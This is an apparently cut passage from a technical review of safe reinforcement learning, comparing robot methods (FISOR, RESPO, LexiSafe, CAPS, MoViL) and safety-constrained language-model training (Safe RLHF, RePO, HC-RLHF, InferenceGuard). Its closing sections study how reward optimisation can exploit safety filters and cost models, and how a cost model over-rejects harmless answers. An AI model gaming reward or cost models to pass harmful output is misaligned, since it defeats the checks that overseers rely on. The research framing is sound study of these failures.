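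The result is a compromise between the safest action and the rest, which can make the feasible region too small. Keswani and colleagues use FISOR's scale, where h is −1 without a violation and 25 with one. If half of the recorded actions in a state have a Q_h of −1 and the other half 25, V_h settles at 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 25 = 1.6. FISOR then treats the state as infeasible, although half of the recorded actions are safe. About 74% of them would have to be safe for V_h to fall to zero.

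### Separate goals inside and outside the region

Inside the feasible region, FISOR looks for reward but uses only actions with Q_h ≤ 0. Outside it, some violation is unavoidable, so FISOR ignores reward and tries to keep the worst violation small. The policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to how often it appears in the data, multiplied by a weight:

| State | Action | Weight |
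|---|---|---|
| V_h(s) ≤ 0 | Q_h(s, a) ≤ 0 | exp(α₁A_r(s, a)) |
| V_h(s) ≤ 0 | Q_h(s, a) > 0 | 0 |
| V_h(s) > 0 | Any | exp(−α₂A_h(s, a)) |

A_r is the reward advantage, Q_r − V_r, and A_h is Q_h − V_h. The constants α₁ and α₂ set how far the policy may depart from the data. Suppose a feasible state has three actions that are equally common in the data, with reward advantages of 2, 0 and −1, and the first is unsafe. With α₁ = 1, the weights are 0, 1 and 0.37, so the policy takes the second action 73% of the time and the third 27%. The unsafe action's weight stays at 0 however high its reward, whereas a Lagrangian agent would take that action if the reward outweighed the penalty.

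A diffusion model learns this weighted distribution. At run time, the agent generates 16 actions and takes the one with the lowest Q_h. FISOR learns the region, the reward values and the policy separately, so errors in the policy don't feed back into the critics. It also has no Lagrange multiplier that could oscillate.

Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on 26 DSRL tasks, with a cost limit of 10 in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere. It stayed within the limit on all of them. The next best method, Constraints Penalized Q-learning, did so on 13 tasks, but its normalised reward was zero or less on 12 of those. FISOR aims for no violations, but it still had some on 19 of the 26 tasks. Its cost averaged about 9 per episode on a task in which a car pushes a box.

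The method depends on both V_h and its goal for infeasible states. Replacing V_h with a cost value to find the feasible region cut the average reward on eight tasks from 0.39 to −0.03, because far too many states looked unsafe. Removing the goal for infeasible states put cost over the limit on five of six tasks, and raised it on one navigation task from 0.33 to 5.46 times the limit. The agent evidently leaves the feasible region often enough to need a goal that brings it back.

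FISOR did less well in the later tests by Chen, Xue and their colleagues. When the data contain no violations, h is the same negative number throughout, so V_h can't mark any state as dangerous.

### Many small violations, and bad luck

Once a violation is unavoidable, V_h gives the agent little guidance. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) points out that V_h depends only on the worst violation, so avoiding smaller ones doesn't change it. A run with violations of 5, 3, 3 and 3 has the same V_h as a run with a single violation of 5. An agent that minimises V_h may therefore go on committing smaller violations indefinitely.

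With only two levels of h, the problem is worse. The car 40 metres from the wall will crash, and h will reach 25, whether or not it brakes. With γ = 0.99, braking lowers V_h from about 21.6 to 20.7, but only because it delays the crash from the 14th step to the 18th. Braking also nearly halves the impact speed, but this doesn't affect V_h.

Ganai and colleagues' method, RESPO, minimises the ordinary cost value V_c in infeasible states, so every violation counts. In a deterministic environment, if the feasible region can be reached again and γ is close enough to 1, the policy with the lowest V_c will return to it, because staying outside keeps adding cost.

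RESPO also handles chance differently. Suppose one crossing of the yard in a hundred ends in a crash, whatever the robot does. The worst possible outcome of crossing is a crash, so a strict definition puts the whole yard outside the feasible region. RESPO instead learns p(s), the probability that even a very safe policy will meet a violation after s, and maximises

(1 − p)(V_r − λV_c) − pV_c

With p = 0.01, reward keeps 99% of its weight, and with p = 1, only cost counts. In between, RESPO merges the two values in proportions that vary by state.

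The estimate p has to change more slowly than the policy. If p changes too fast, it measures the risk of the current policy, which may be taking avoidable risks, and the agent gives up reward in states where a better policy would be safe. If p changes too slowly, λ may become very large in the meantime. Both errors made the agent overcautious in tests.

Unlike FISOR, RESPO learns by trial and error, so it violates constraints during training. In a task where a robot presses buttons among moving obstacles, an earlier agent based on V_h earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations. When Ganai and colleagues replaced V_c with V_h in RESPO, its costs became very high. An ordinary Lagrangian agent with a cost limit of zero had few violations but earned almost no reward.

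### Cost first, then reward

Strict priority for safety can give up a lot of reward to avoid a little harm. If every detour at the junction has a cost of exactly 1, only waiting avoids all violations, so FISOR would make the robot wait even if the detour earned 7,000 instead of 7.

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still puts safety first but allows some cost, up to a limit. It ranks the objectives in lexicographic order, which means it compares policies on reward only when they tie on safety. All policies within the cost limit count as tied, so the best policy is the one among them with the highest reward. With the junction's limit of 2, that is again the policy that takes the shortcut a third of the time and earns 8.

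LexiSafe trains one network in two phases. The first copies recorded actions with weights exp(−β_cA_c), where A_c is the cost advantage, Q_c − V_c, so cheaper actions count for more. The second uses the weights

exp(β_rA_r − λA_c)

and keeps a price on cost so that the network doesn't forget what it learned in the first phase. β_c and β_r set how strongly the advantages count. The published algorithm alternates between the phases at every training step, so the order is looser than the name suggests, and the second phase is a Lagrangian method. It also sets λ from costs estimated on recorded data, which may not match the costs of the new policy.

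LexiSafe stayed within its cost limit and earned more reward than FISOR on each of 12 tasks. The gap was largest for a swimming robot, where LexiSafe's normalised reward was 0.51 and FISOR's was −0.04. LexiSafe also had a higher cost on every task, so part of its advantage comes from using more of the cost limit than FISOR does. For the swimmer, LexiSafe's cost was 92% of the limit.

The ordering is more useful when there are several kinds of harm. Yang and colleagues used LexiSafe to train a simulated driver first to avoid crashes, then to respect a speed limit and finally to earn reward. Costs fell in that order, and the order of improvement changed when the team put the speed limit first. An agent that subtracted both costs from its reward failed to meet the limits at any of the four crash weights tried, from 10 to 5,000. With LexiSafe, the designer has to choose an order and a limit for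 each cost but doesn't have to guess how many speeding violations are as bad as one crash.

One theorem bounds the cost of the policy from the first phase, and another bounds how much reward the final policy loses. Neither provides the most important bound, which is on the cost of the policy after reward training.

### Choosing which gradient to follow

Even with separate values, each training step can move the policy in only one direction. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* chooses that direction by comparing estimated cost with the limit. If cost is below the limit by more than a margin called the slack, the agent follows the reward gradient. If cost is above the limit by more than the slack, the agent follows the direction that lowers cost. In between, it combines the two directions.

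Earlier, a policy had a reward gradient of (3, 1) and a cost gradient of (2, −1), so the direction that lowers cost fastest is (−2, 1). The inner product of (3, 1) and (−2, 1) is −5, which means that they are more than 90 degrees apart. The method then removes from each direction the part that works against the other:

(3, 1) + (−2, 1) = (1, 2)

(−2, 1) + 0.5 × (3, 1) = (−0.5, 1.5)

For small steps, the first result raises reward without changing cost, and the second lowers cost without changing reward. Their average is (0.25, 1.75). A step of size 0.1 in this direction raises reward by about 0.25 and lowers cost by about 0.125. A plain average of the original directions would have raised reward by the same amount but left cost unchanged. If the original directions are 90 degrees apart or less, the method uses their plain average.

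When the two directions are exactly opposed, nothing remains of either, and training stops. This always happens at the junction for a robot that mixes the shortcut and the detour, because every extra shortcut raises both reward and cost. With a limit of 2 and a slack of 0.5, a robot that starts by always taking the detour stops learning when its cost reaches 1.5, with a reward of 7.5. One that starts with the shortcut stops learning at a cost of 2.5, which is still over the limit. Shrinking the slack during training solves this. In one of the paper's tests, the slack fell from 20 to zero and cost settled at the limit.

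The method outperformed several earlier ones on running tasks. On some tasks, however, it ignored safety for the first 640,000 steps to encourage exploration, so we can learn little from the results about harm during training.

*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three zones for offline learning. A diffusion model first learns to imitate the recorded actions. The diffusion model then pulls a much simpler policy towards those actions during training. After training, the agent uses only the simple policy, which can act quickly. The method chooses the zone using a cost estimate, which it raises where several critics disagree, as CAL does. If the critics share an error, the agent can still follow the reward gradient when it should be reducing cost.

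On four running tasks with a cost limit of 10, costs were between 0 and 0.89 of the limit, and normalised rewards were between 0.68 and 0.88. Four tasks of one type are a narrow test, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding violations completely is still difficult. They also prove that a policy close to the recorded one can't have a much higher cost, but their bound on the difference has (1 − γ)² in its denominator. With γ = 0.99, a closeness measure of 0.01 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the bound on the extra discounted cost is at least 1,400, although no policy's total discounted cost can exceed 100.

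### Switching between two policies

Another way to avoid a compromise within one policy is to train several policies and choose among their actions at every step. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called CAPS. In its main version, one policy maximises only reward and the other minimises only cost. Each proposes an action. CAPS discards an action if its cost value plus the cost so far in the run exceeds the limit, then takes the remaining action with the higher reward value. If both actions are discarded, it takes the one with the lower cost value.

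At the junction, the reward-seeking policy proposes the shortcut and the cautious one proposes waiting. CAPS rejects the shortcut and waits, because neither policy proposed the detour. A third policy, trained on Q_r − λQ_c with λ between 1 and 7, would propose the detour. In the experiments, four policies did better than two, but eight added little. Chemingui and colleagues still preferred two because it is simpler. They also had the two policies share most of one network, which made both less extreme.

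Since the limit enters only when the agent acts, CAPS can adapt to a new one without retraining. In the main test, it kept to the limit on 34 of 38 DSRL tasks, compared with 19 for the Constrained Decision Transformer, which can also adapt. Those figures average the normalised costs over three limits. At individual limits, CAPS did much worse when the limit was tight:

| Limit in Safety-Gymnasium | Limit elsewhere | Tasks within limit: CAPS | Tasks within limit: Constrained Decision Transformer |
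|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 18 of 38 | 11 of 38 |
| 20 | 10 | 28 of 38 | 16 of 38 |
| 40 | 20 | 33 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| 80 | 40 | 33 of 38 | 25 of 38 |

One would expect this from errors in the cost value, which matter more when the limit is low. The safety theorem assumes an exact cost value. It also allows extra cost of ε for each remaining step to account for chance. Here ε is the largest difference in lowest achievable cost between states that the same action might lead to. Over 1,000 steps, an ε of only 0.05 allows 50 units of extra cost.

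### Reward that the agent can never collect

CAPS calculates the cost value as if the agent will be as careful as possible after its next action, and the reward value as if the agent will go after every reward, but no single policy does both.

Suppose a robot with a cost limit of 2 comes to a fork. The left branch leads to a gate, where the robot can either cross a yard for a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, or stop, with no reward and no cost. The right branch has a reward of 7 and no cost. Going left has a reward value of 10, because the robot could cross, and a cost value of 0, because it could stop. CAPS therefore goes left. At the gate, crossing would exceed the limit, so the robot stops and earns nothing, when it could have earned 7 by going right.

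FISOR can make the same mistake. Going left has a Q_h of zero or less, and FISOR's reward critic ignores safety, so the left branch looks better. Zheng and colleagues prove separately that maximising the reward advantage maximises reward and that the rule on Q_h keeps a policy safe. At the fork, though, applying both gives a safe policy with needlessly low reward.

Constraints Penalized Q-learning avoids the problem by counting future reward only if the next action passes its cost test, so the left branch would be worth 0. An agent can keep the two values separate when it chooses actions, but its reward value should still leave out reward it will never be allowed to collect.

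### Errors at the boundary

FISOR's behaviour changes abruptly at the edge of the feasible region. If it misclassifies the car's state at 50 metres as feasible, the car keeps seeking reward when it should brake, and if it misclassifies a safe state as infeasible, the agent ignores reward there. A small error in a Lagrangian agent's cost estimate shifts its score only slightly, though that can be enough to change its choice.

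FISOR reduces the danger by taking the safest of 16 actions, and its estimates tend to be too cautious anyway. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) measured this with a simulated car that has to steer around a round obstacle, a problem simple enough to calculate the true boundary between safe and unsafe states numerically. FISOR rejected 5.5% of the safe states but accepted no unsafe ones.

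The discount can cause errors in the opposite direction. With γ = 0.99 and h equal to −1 or 25, an unavoidable violation n steps ahead gives V_h = 26γⁿ − 1. This is negative when n exceeds 324, so an agent would treat a violation that far ahead as avoidable.

Wang and Zhang's method, MoViL, uses no discount and learns the feasible region in layers. Layer 0 contains every state that breaks no rule. Each later layer keeps only the states from which some action leads to a state in the previous layer, so layer k contains the states from which the agent can stay safe for k more steps. The car 40 metres from the wall hits it on the 18th step even with full braking, so its state is in layer 17 but not in layer 18. The layers shrink towards the true feasible region.

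A network learns each layer as a yes-or-no question, so the training targets don't shrink with distance. But if a layer wrongly leaves out a safe state, later layers may also drop the states that lead to it. MoViL therefore keeps any state that was followed by enough safe steps in a recorded run. In the steering test, MoViL rejected only 0.6% of the safe states but accepted 0.4% of the unsafe ones. Nobody knows the true boundary for the more complex benchmark robots, so this comparison can't be repeated there.

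When the agent runs, an ordinary imitation policy proposes an action, and MoViL certifies it if two networks both estimate at least a 99% chance that it leads to a safe state. Otherwise, the agent compares ten actions close to the proposed one and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost, without certifying it. The cost prediction also assumes that the agent will then behave like the recorded policy, which may have been careless.

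On 17 DSRL tasks with a cost limit of 10, MoViL stayed within the limit every time and FISOR did so on 16.

| Tasks | Reward: FISOR | Cost: FISOR | Reward: MoViL | Cost: MoViL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 robot tasks | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| 9 driving tasks | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.03 |

Much of the reward comes from imitation, because the policy copies the most rewarding fifth of the recorded runs with a cost of at most 10. On the robot tasks, imitation alone earned more reward than MoViL, but its cost was close to the limit. Taking the action with the lowest predicted cost at every step gave less reward and a higher cost than MoViL, which is consistent with selection bias in the cost estimates.

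FOCAL, from Keswani and colleagues, uses other methods to limit the damage from boundary errors. It trains two versions of Q_h and uses the higher estimate. For each recorded step, it trains the policy with either the reward critic, if the state is feasible, or the hazard critic, if it is infeasible. It leaves out steps that took an unsafe action in a feasible state and steps where its estimates contradict each other.

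FOCAL also stays closer to typical recorded actions near danger. It generates actions from random numbers, and the spread of those numbers shrinks as V_h rises towards zero, from its full size at −1 to 30% of that at −0.3. FOCAL met the cost limits on every DSRL task that Keswani and colleagues tested it on. In an emergency, though, the right action may be one that the recorded drivers hardly ever took.

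### Safe states that nobody recorded

Every offline method that learns the feasible region is limited by the behaviour in its data. If the recorded drivers rarely braked hard, a state from which only hard braking avoids a crash will look infeasible. By default, MoViL counts a state as feasible only if safe continuations make up at least 10% of the recorded behaviour there, or if a recorded run shows that the state is safe. Its theorem guarantees recovery only of the part of the feasible region that the data support well enough.

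Leaving such states out is often sensible, because a policy trained on the same data might not brake hard reliably either. More data of the same kind may not help much, since Wang and Zhang got about the same reward and cost on three tasks when they trained the safety networks on only a quarter of the data. That suggests the data were repetitive, not that they covered every safe state.

Zheng and colleagues propose letting FISOR continue to learn in the environment after offline training. This would let it discover safe states that are missing from the recordings. But the agent could only find out whether a state just outside its estimated region is safe by going there and risking a violation.

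## Does the same conflict arise in language models with separate reward and cost models?

Developers can train a chatbot with the same two signals. A reward model scores how helpful an answer is, and a cost model scores how harmful it is. The conflict arises when someone asks for something harmful, because a full and well-organised answer can score high on both. A refusal is safe but doesn't help the person asking.

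The methods for robots apply fairly directly to language models. The main difference is that the cost is now a learned estimate too, and there is much less evidence about its errors.

### Scores for whole answers

Here the policy is the language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. The reward and cost models usually score only the finished answer. These scores are themselves predictions, and critics estimate them from unfinished answers.

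In the robot tests, a simulator reports every collision. For a chatbot, people or other AI models compare pairs of answers, and the cost model learns to reproduce their judgements. Under the usual formula, the probability that a judge finds answer A more harmful than answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(C(A) − C(B)))

where C is the cost. A difference of 2 means that the judge picks A 88% of the time. The cost therefore has no physical unit, and a limit of 3 is not three of anything.

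*BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of helpfulness and safety judgements, provides some evidence against a general conflict. Across its answers, the helpfulness reward had no significant correlation with the safety label. But a tempting policy can still exist if the most helpful answers to harmful requests are harmful.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) extended the constrained problem to language models. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train a chatbot on people's preferences.

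Their workers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violation. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For a prompt about how to become a serial killer, for example, the answer that complies ranks above the refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

The cost model learns from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The labels fix the zero point, so a harmful answer should have a positive cost and a harmless one a negative cost. Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this is hard to enforce with neural networks because it covers every possible response. Dai and colleagues limit the average cost instead, using a Lagrange multiplier with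 the update

λ ← λ × exp(αλ(J_c − limit))

where α is a step size and J_c is a moving average of the cost model's scores. With λ = 1, α = 0.04 and an average cost 2 above the limit, λ rises by about 8%. Because the cost model does the measuring, λ falls if it scores harmful answers as harmless. A further penalty keeps the language model close to its starting version.

The researchers ran three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, a small open model. The cost limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. Each round used new labels, reward models and cost models, and from the second round on, they added prompts that had provoked harmful answers. Workers judged 53.1% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.5% after the third round. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, equivalent to beating the original about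 89% and 80% of the time. Both scores could improve because Alpaca-7B was evidently far from the best permitted policy.

Dai and colleagues also asked workers for a single overall preference among answers from the first round. The workers agreed with each other 61.7% of the time, compared with 69.0% when they judged helpfulness separately and 66.5% when they judged safety separately. Training on the single preference made the model more helpful but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

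The researchers then kept the two models but fixed the weight on cost, testing seven values from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as Safe RLHF. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, judged these comparisons. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same scheme to models that also take images.

### When harmless answers pay for harmful ones

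When costs can be negative, a limit on the average cost can allow harmful answers because safe answers offset them. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give an example of two answers with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of 0, although the second answer is harmful. If every answer had one of these two costs, up to two thirds of them could be harmful under a limit of 0, and up to 47% under a limit of −3.

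Their method, RePO, replaces each cost with max(C, 0), so very harmless answers earn no credit. It trains harmless answers for helpfulness alone and harmful ones on a mixture of reward and cost. The weight on cost never falls, though the researchers cap it. In one test, they started from a model whose average cost was already within the limit, even though nearly half its answers were harmful. Training with a limit on average cost did not make the model safer, but RePO reduced the number of harmful answers.

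The table shows the share of answers judged harmless and the change in average reward from the starting model.

| Starting model | Training | Harmless: cost model | Harmless: GPT-4 | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
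| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

GPT-4 judged mostly different prompts from the cost model, so the two columns aren't comparable and the gap between them isn't the cost model's error rate. The ranking of the methods is more reliable because it is the same under both judges, and only one of them was used in training.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. For any cost level, the trained model should be no more likely than a reference model to give an answer that exceeds it. This constraint covers rare, very harmful answers that barely change the average cost, but it is weaker when the reference model is less safe.

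### Limits that come with a guarantee

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test to Safe RLHF. During training, their method, HC-RLHF, requires

average cost + K × standard deviation of the costs ≤ limit

where K depends on the sample size and the desired confidence. The trained model then answers prompts held back from training. If an upper confidence bound on its average cost is above the limit, the method returns no model at all.

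With a permitted failure rate of 10%, none of 30 trials returned a model over the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials without a failure would happen about 4% of the time. In a second test, with one trial per limit, HC-RLHF met all five limits from 0 to −12, while Safe RLHF failed to meet the limits of −9 and −12. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answer more harmless in 46% of comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 29%.

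The guarantee covers sampling error, which is the smaller problem, since the margin is only about 0.1 with 4,000 test answers and a standard deviation of 5. It doesn't cover errors in the cost model, and it assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as in the test. HC-RLHF's cost model also learns from comparisons alone, without the safety labels. Adding 5 to every cost would leave all the comparisons unchanged, so this training doesn't tie a cost of zero to the boundary between harmless and harmful.

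*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed penalty, λ × max(0, average cost − limit). According to its theorem, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest absolute reward. But if rewards can be negative, the required λ is twice that. With rewards between −10 and 10 and ε = 0.1, λ would have to be at least 200. The experiments use a moderate λ chosen by trial, so the theorem doesn't certify those models. Like the test in HC-RLHF, the penalty limits only the average of the learned cost.

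### Guiding the choice of words

Designers can also leave the language model unchanged and use critics during generation. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called InferenceGuard. As in Sauté RL, the state includes the remaining cost budget.

A small critic uses the language model's internal state to predict the final reward and whether any budget will be left at the end. The language model generates several continuations, one block of tokens at a time. InferenceGuard scores each continuation by its predicted reward if the critic predicts a better-than-even chance of staying within budget, and gives it a large penalty otherwise. It keeps the few with the highest scores and repeats until the answer is complete.

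On a standard set of safety prompts, with a budget of 10, 91.0% of the answers from Alpaca-7B stayed within budget, as did 100% of those from Beaver-7B-v3, which Safe RLHF had already made safer. Competing methods that used a fixed Lagrangian score often had a reasonable average cost, but all of them let some answers exceed the budget.

The "almost surely" in the title refers to a theorem about the optimal policy, which assumes that a safe policy exists and that costs are never negative. A search over a few drafts may not find that policy, and with Alpaca-7B about one answer in eleven exceeded the cost budget. Safe RLHF's own cost model scored the answers, so even the 100% result means only that this model detected no violations. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, to future work.

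*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also keeps the language model frozen. It uses a calibrated multiplier to combine the reward and cost models' scores, which again limits cost only on average.

### Robots that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SafeVLA, which treats training such a model as a constrained Markov decision process with a limit on each kind of safety cost. SafeVLA's designers define what counts as unsafe, provoke that behaviour, turn it into costs for training, and test the robot in several scenarios.

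*VLSA* (2025) objects that this kind of training makes safety a soft goal, with no explicit mechanism to enforce a boundary once the robot is running. *ShieldVLA* (2026) objects to Lagrangian training on similar grounds. Its method learns from images which states are still safe, then optimizes for reward inside that region and for recovery near its edge, much as FISOR does. In the paper's own tests across five benchmarks, ShieldVLA had 57% less safety cost than SafeVLA on average, and its success rate was 0.13 higher.

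Learned costs can be a problem for physical robots too. *ShieldVLA* gets its safety scores from a vision-language model that follows a written rubric, so its critic can inherit that model's mistakes. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains on future costs that it predicts with a learned video model of the robot's surroundings.

### What cost models get wrong

A cost model can classify a harmful answer as harmless or a harmless one as harmful. The Safe RLHF cost models classified 95.6%, 84.5% and 85.9% of answers correctly on test data from the three rounds. These figures don't separate the two kinds of error.

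Pandit and colleagues used both Safe RLHF's cost model and their own to score 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model. Human experts judged the same answers.

| Cost model | Answers passed as safe | Safe according to experts | Unsafe according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | 786 | 714 | 72 |

At least 714 of the answers were safe, so Safe RLHF's cost model wrongly rejected at least 628. The researchers attribute this to the model's sensitivity to alarming words. For example, it gave a bad score to a refusal that called a request "dangerous and unethical". On XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, it scored 0.07 by the researchers' measure, compared with 0.89 for human judges and 0.91 for the researchers' own model.

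The new cost model rejects far fewer harmless answers than Safe RLHF's model, but it misses a larger share of the harmful ones. It passed 72 of at most 286 unsafe answers, or at least 25%. Safe RLHF's model passed 8 of at least 72, or at most about 11%.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Peng and colleagues, who found that the first-round version of Safe RLHF's cost model passed 90.6% of a Safe RLHF model's answers, compared with 9.4% here. The two tests must have used different prompts, versions of the cost model or ways of converting its scores. Pandit and colleagues were also testing a rival product, and they count any information that could assist misuse as unsafe, whatever the user's intent.

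They also offer a mathematical explanation, but it doesn't apply to the formula that Dai and colleagues published. They argue that five answers give ten pairwise comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons could outweigh the labels and push a harmless answer above zero. In the published formula, every comparison comes with the labels of both answers, so the labels aren't outnumbered in this way.

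### Does optimisation find the mistakes?

The best evidence concerns systems that generate many answers and choose one. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study a system that samples N answers, discards those that a safety filter rejects, and returns the one with the highest reward. Suppose 1% of all sampled answers are harmful, pass the filter and score higher than any harmless answer. The system then returns a harmful answer 63% of the time with N = 100 and 99% of the time with N = 500, even though the filter rarely makes a mistake.

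They tested this on 714 prompts that ask for harmful content, with 256 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, Safe RLHF's reward model ranked them, and a separate classifier judged whether the top-ranked answer was harmful. As the number of answers to choose from (N) grew from 1 to 256, the share of top-ranked answers judged harmful rose from 9.1% to 13.4%.

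With a different reward model, Skywork, the share of harmful winners fell to 6.8%. The answers and the filter were the same, so the difference came from the ranking. At N = 256, 1.6% of the winners were harmful because no harmless answer was available, whichever reward model did the ranking. The other harmful winners outscored a harmless answer, which happened in 11.7% of cases with Safe RLHF's reward model and 5.3% with Skywork. So optimising for reward can favour harmful answers that the filter missed, but it doesn't always.

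Wachi and colleagues also tried keeping the choice closer to a random pick among the accepted answers. This limits how much the ranking can amplify the filter's mistakes, but it can't remove harmful answers that the filter has already let through. With Skywork, 8.7% of the chosen answers were harmful, slightly more than when the highest-reward answer was taken. A classifier decided which answers were harmful, and its errors affect all of these percentages.

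Training could have a stronger effect because it changes which answers the model writes, but direct evidence is missing. Peng and colleagues mention that badly scaled training objectives can lead a model to write meaningless text that scores well with the reward and cost models, but they give no figures. In Safe RLHF, the cost models' accuracy fell after the first round. This may be because the language model learned to exploit them, or because later rounds added prompts chosen for having defeated the previous model, which may have been harder to judge. Separating these explanations would require holding the prompts and the cost model fixed and having people check the answers the cost model passes as training proceeds.
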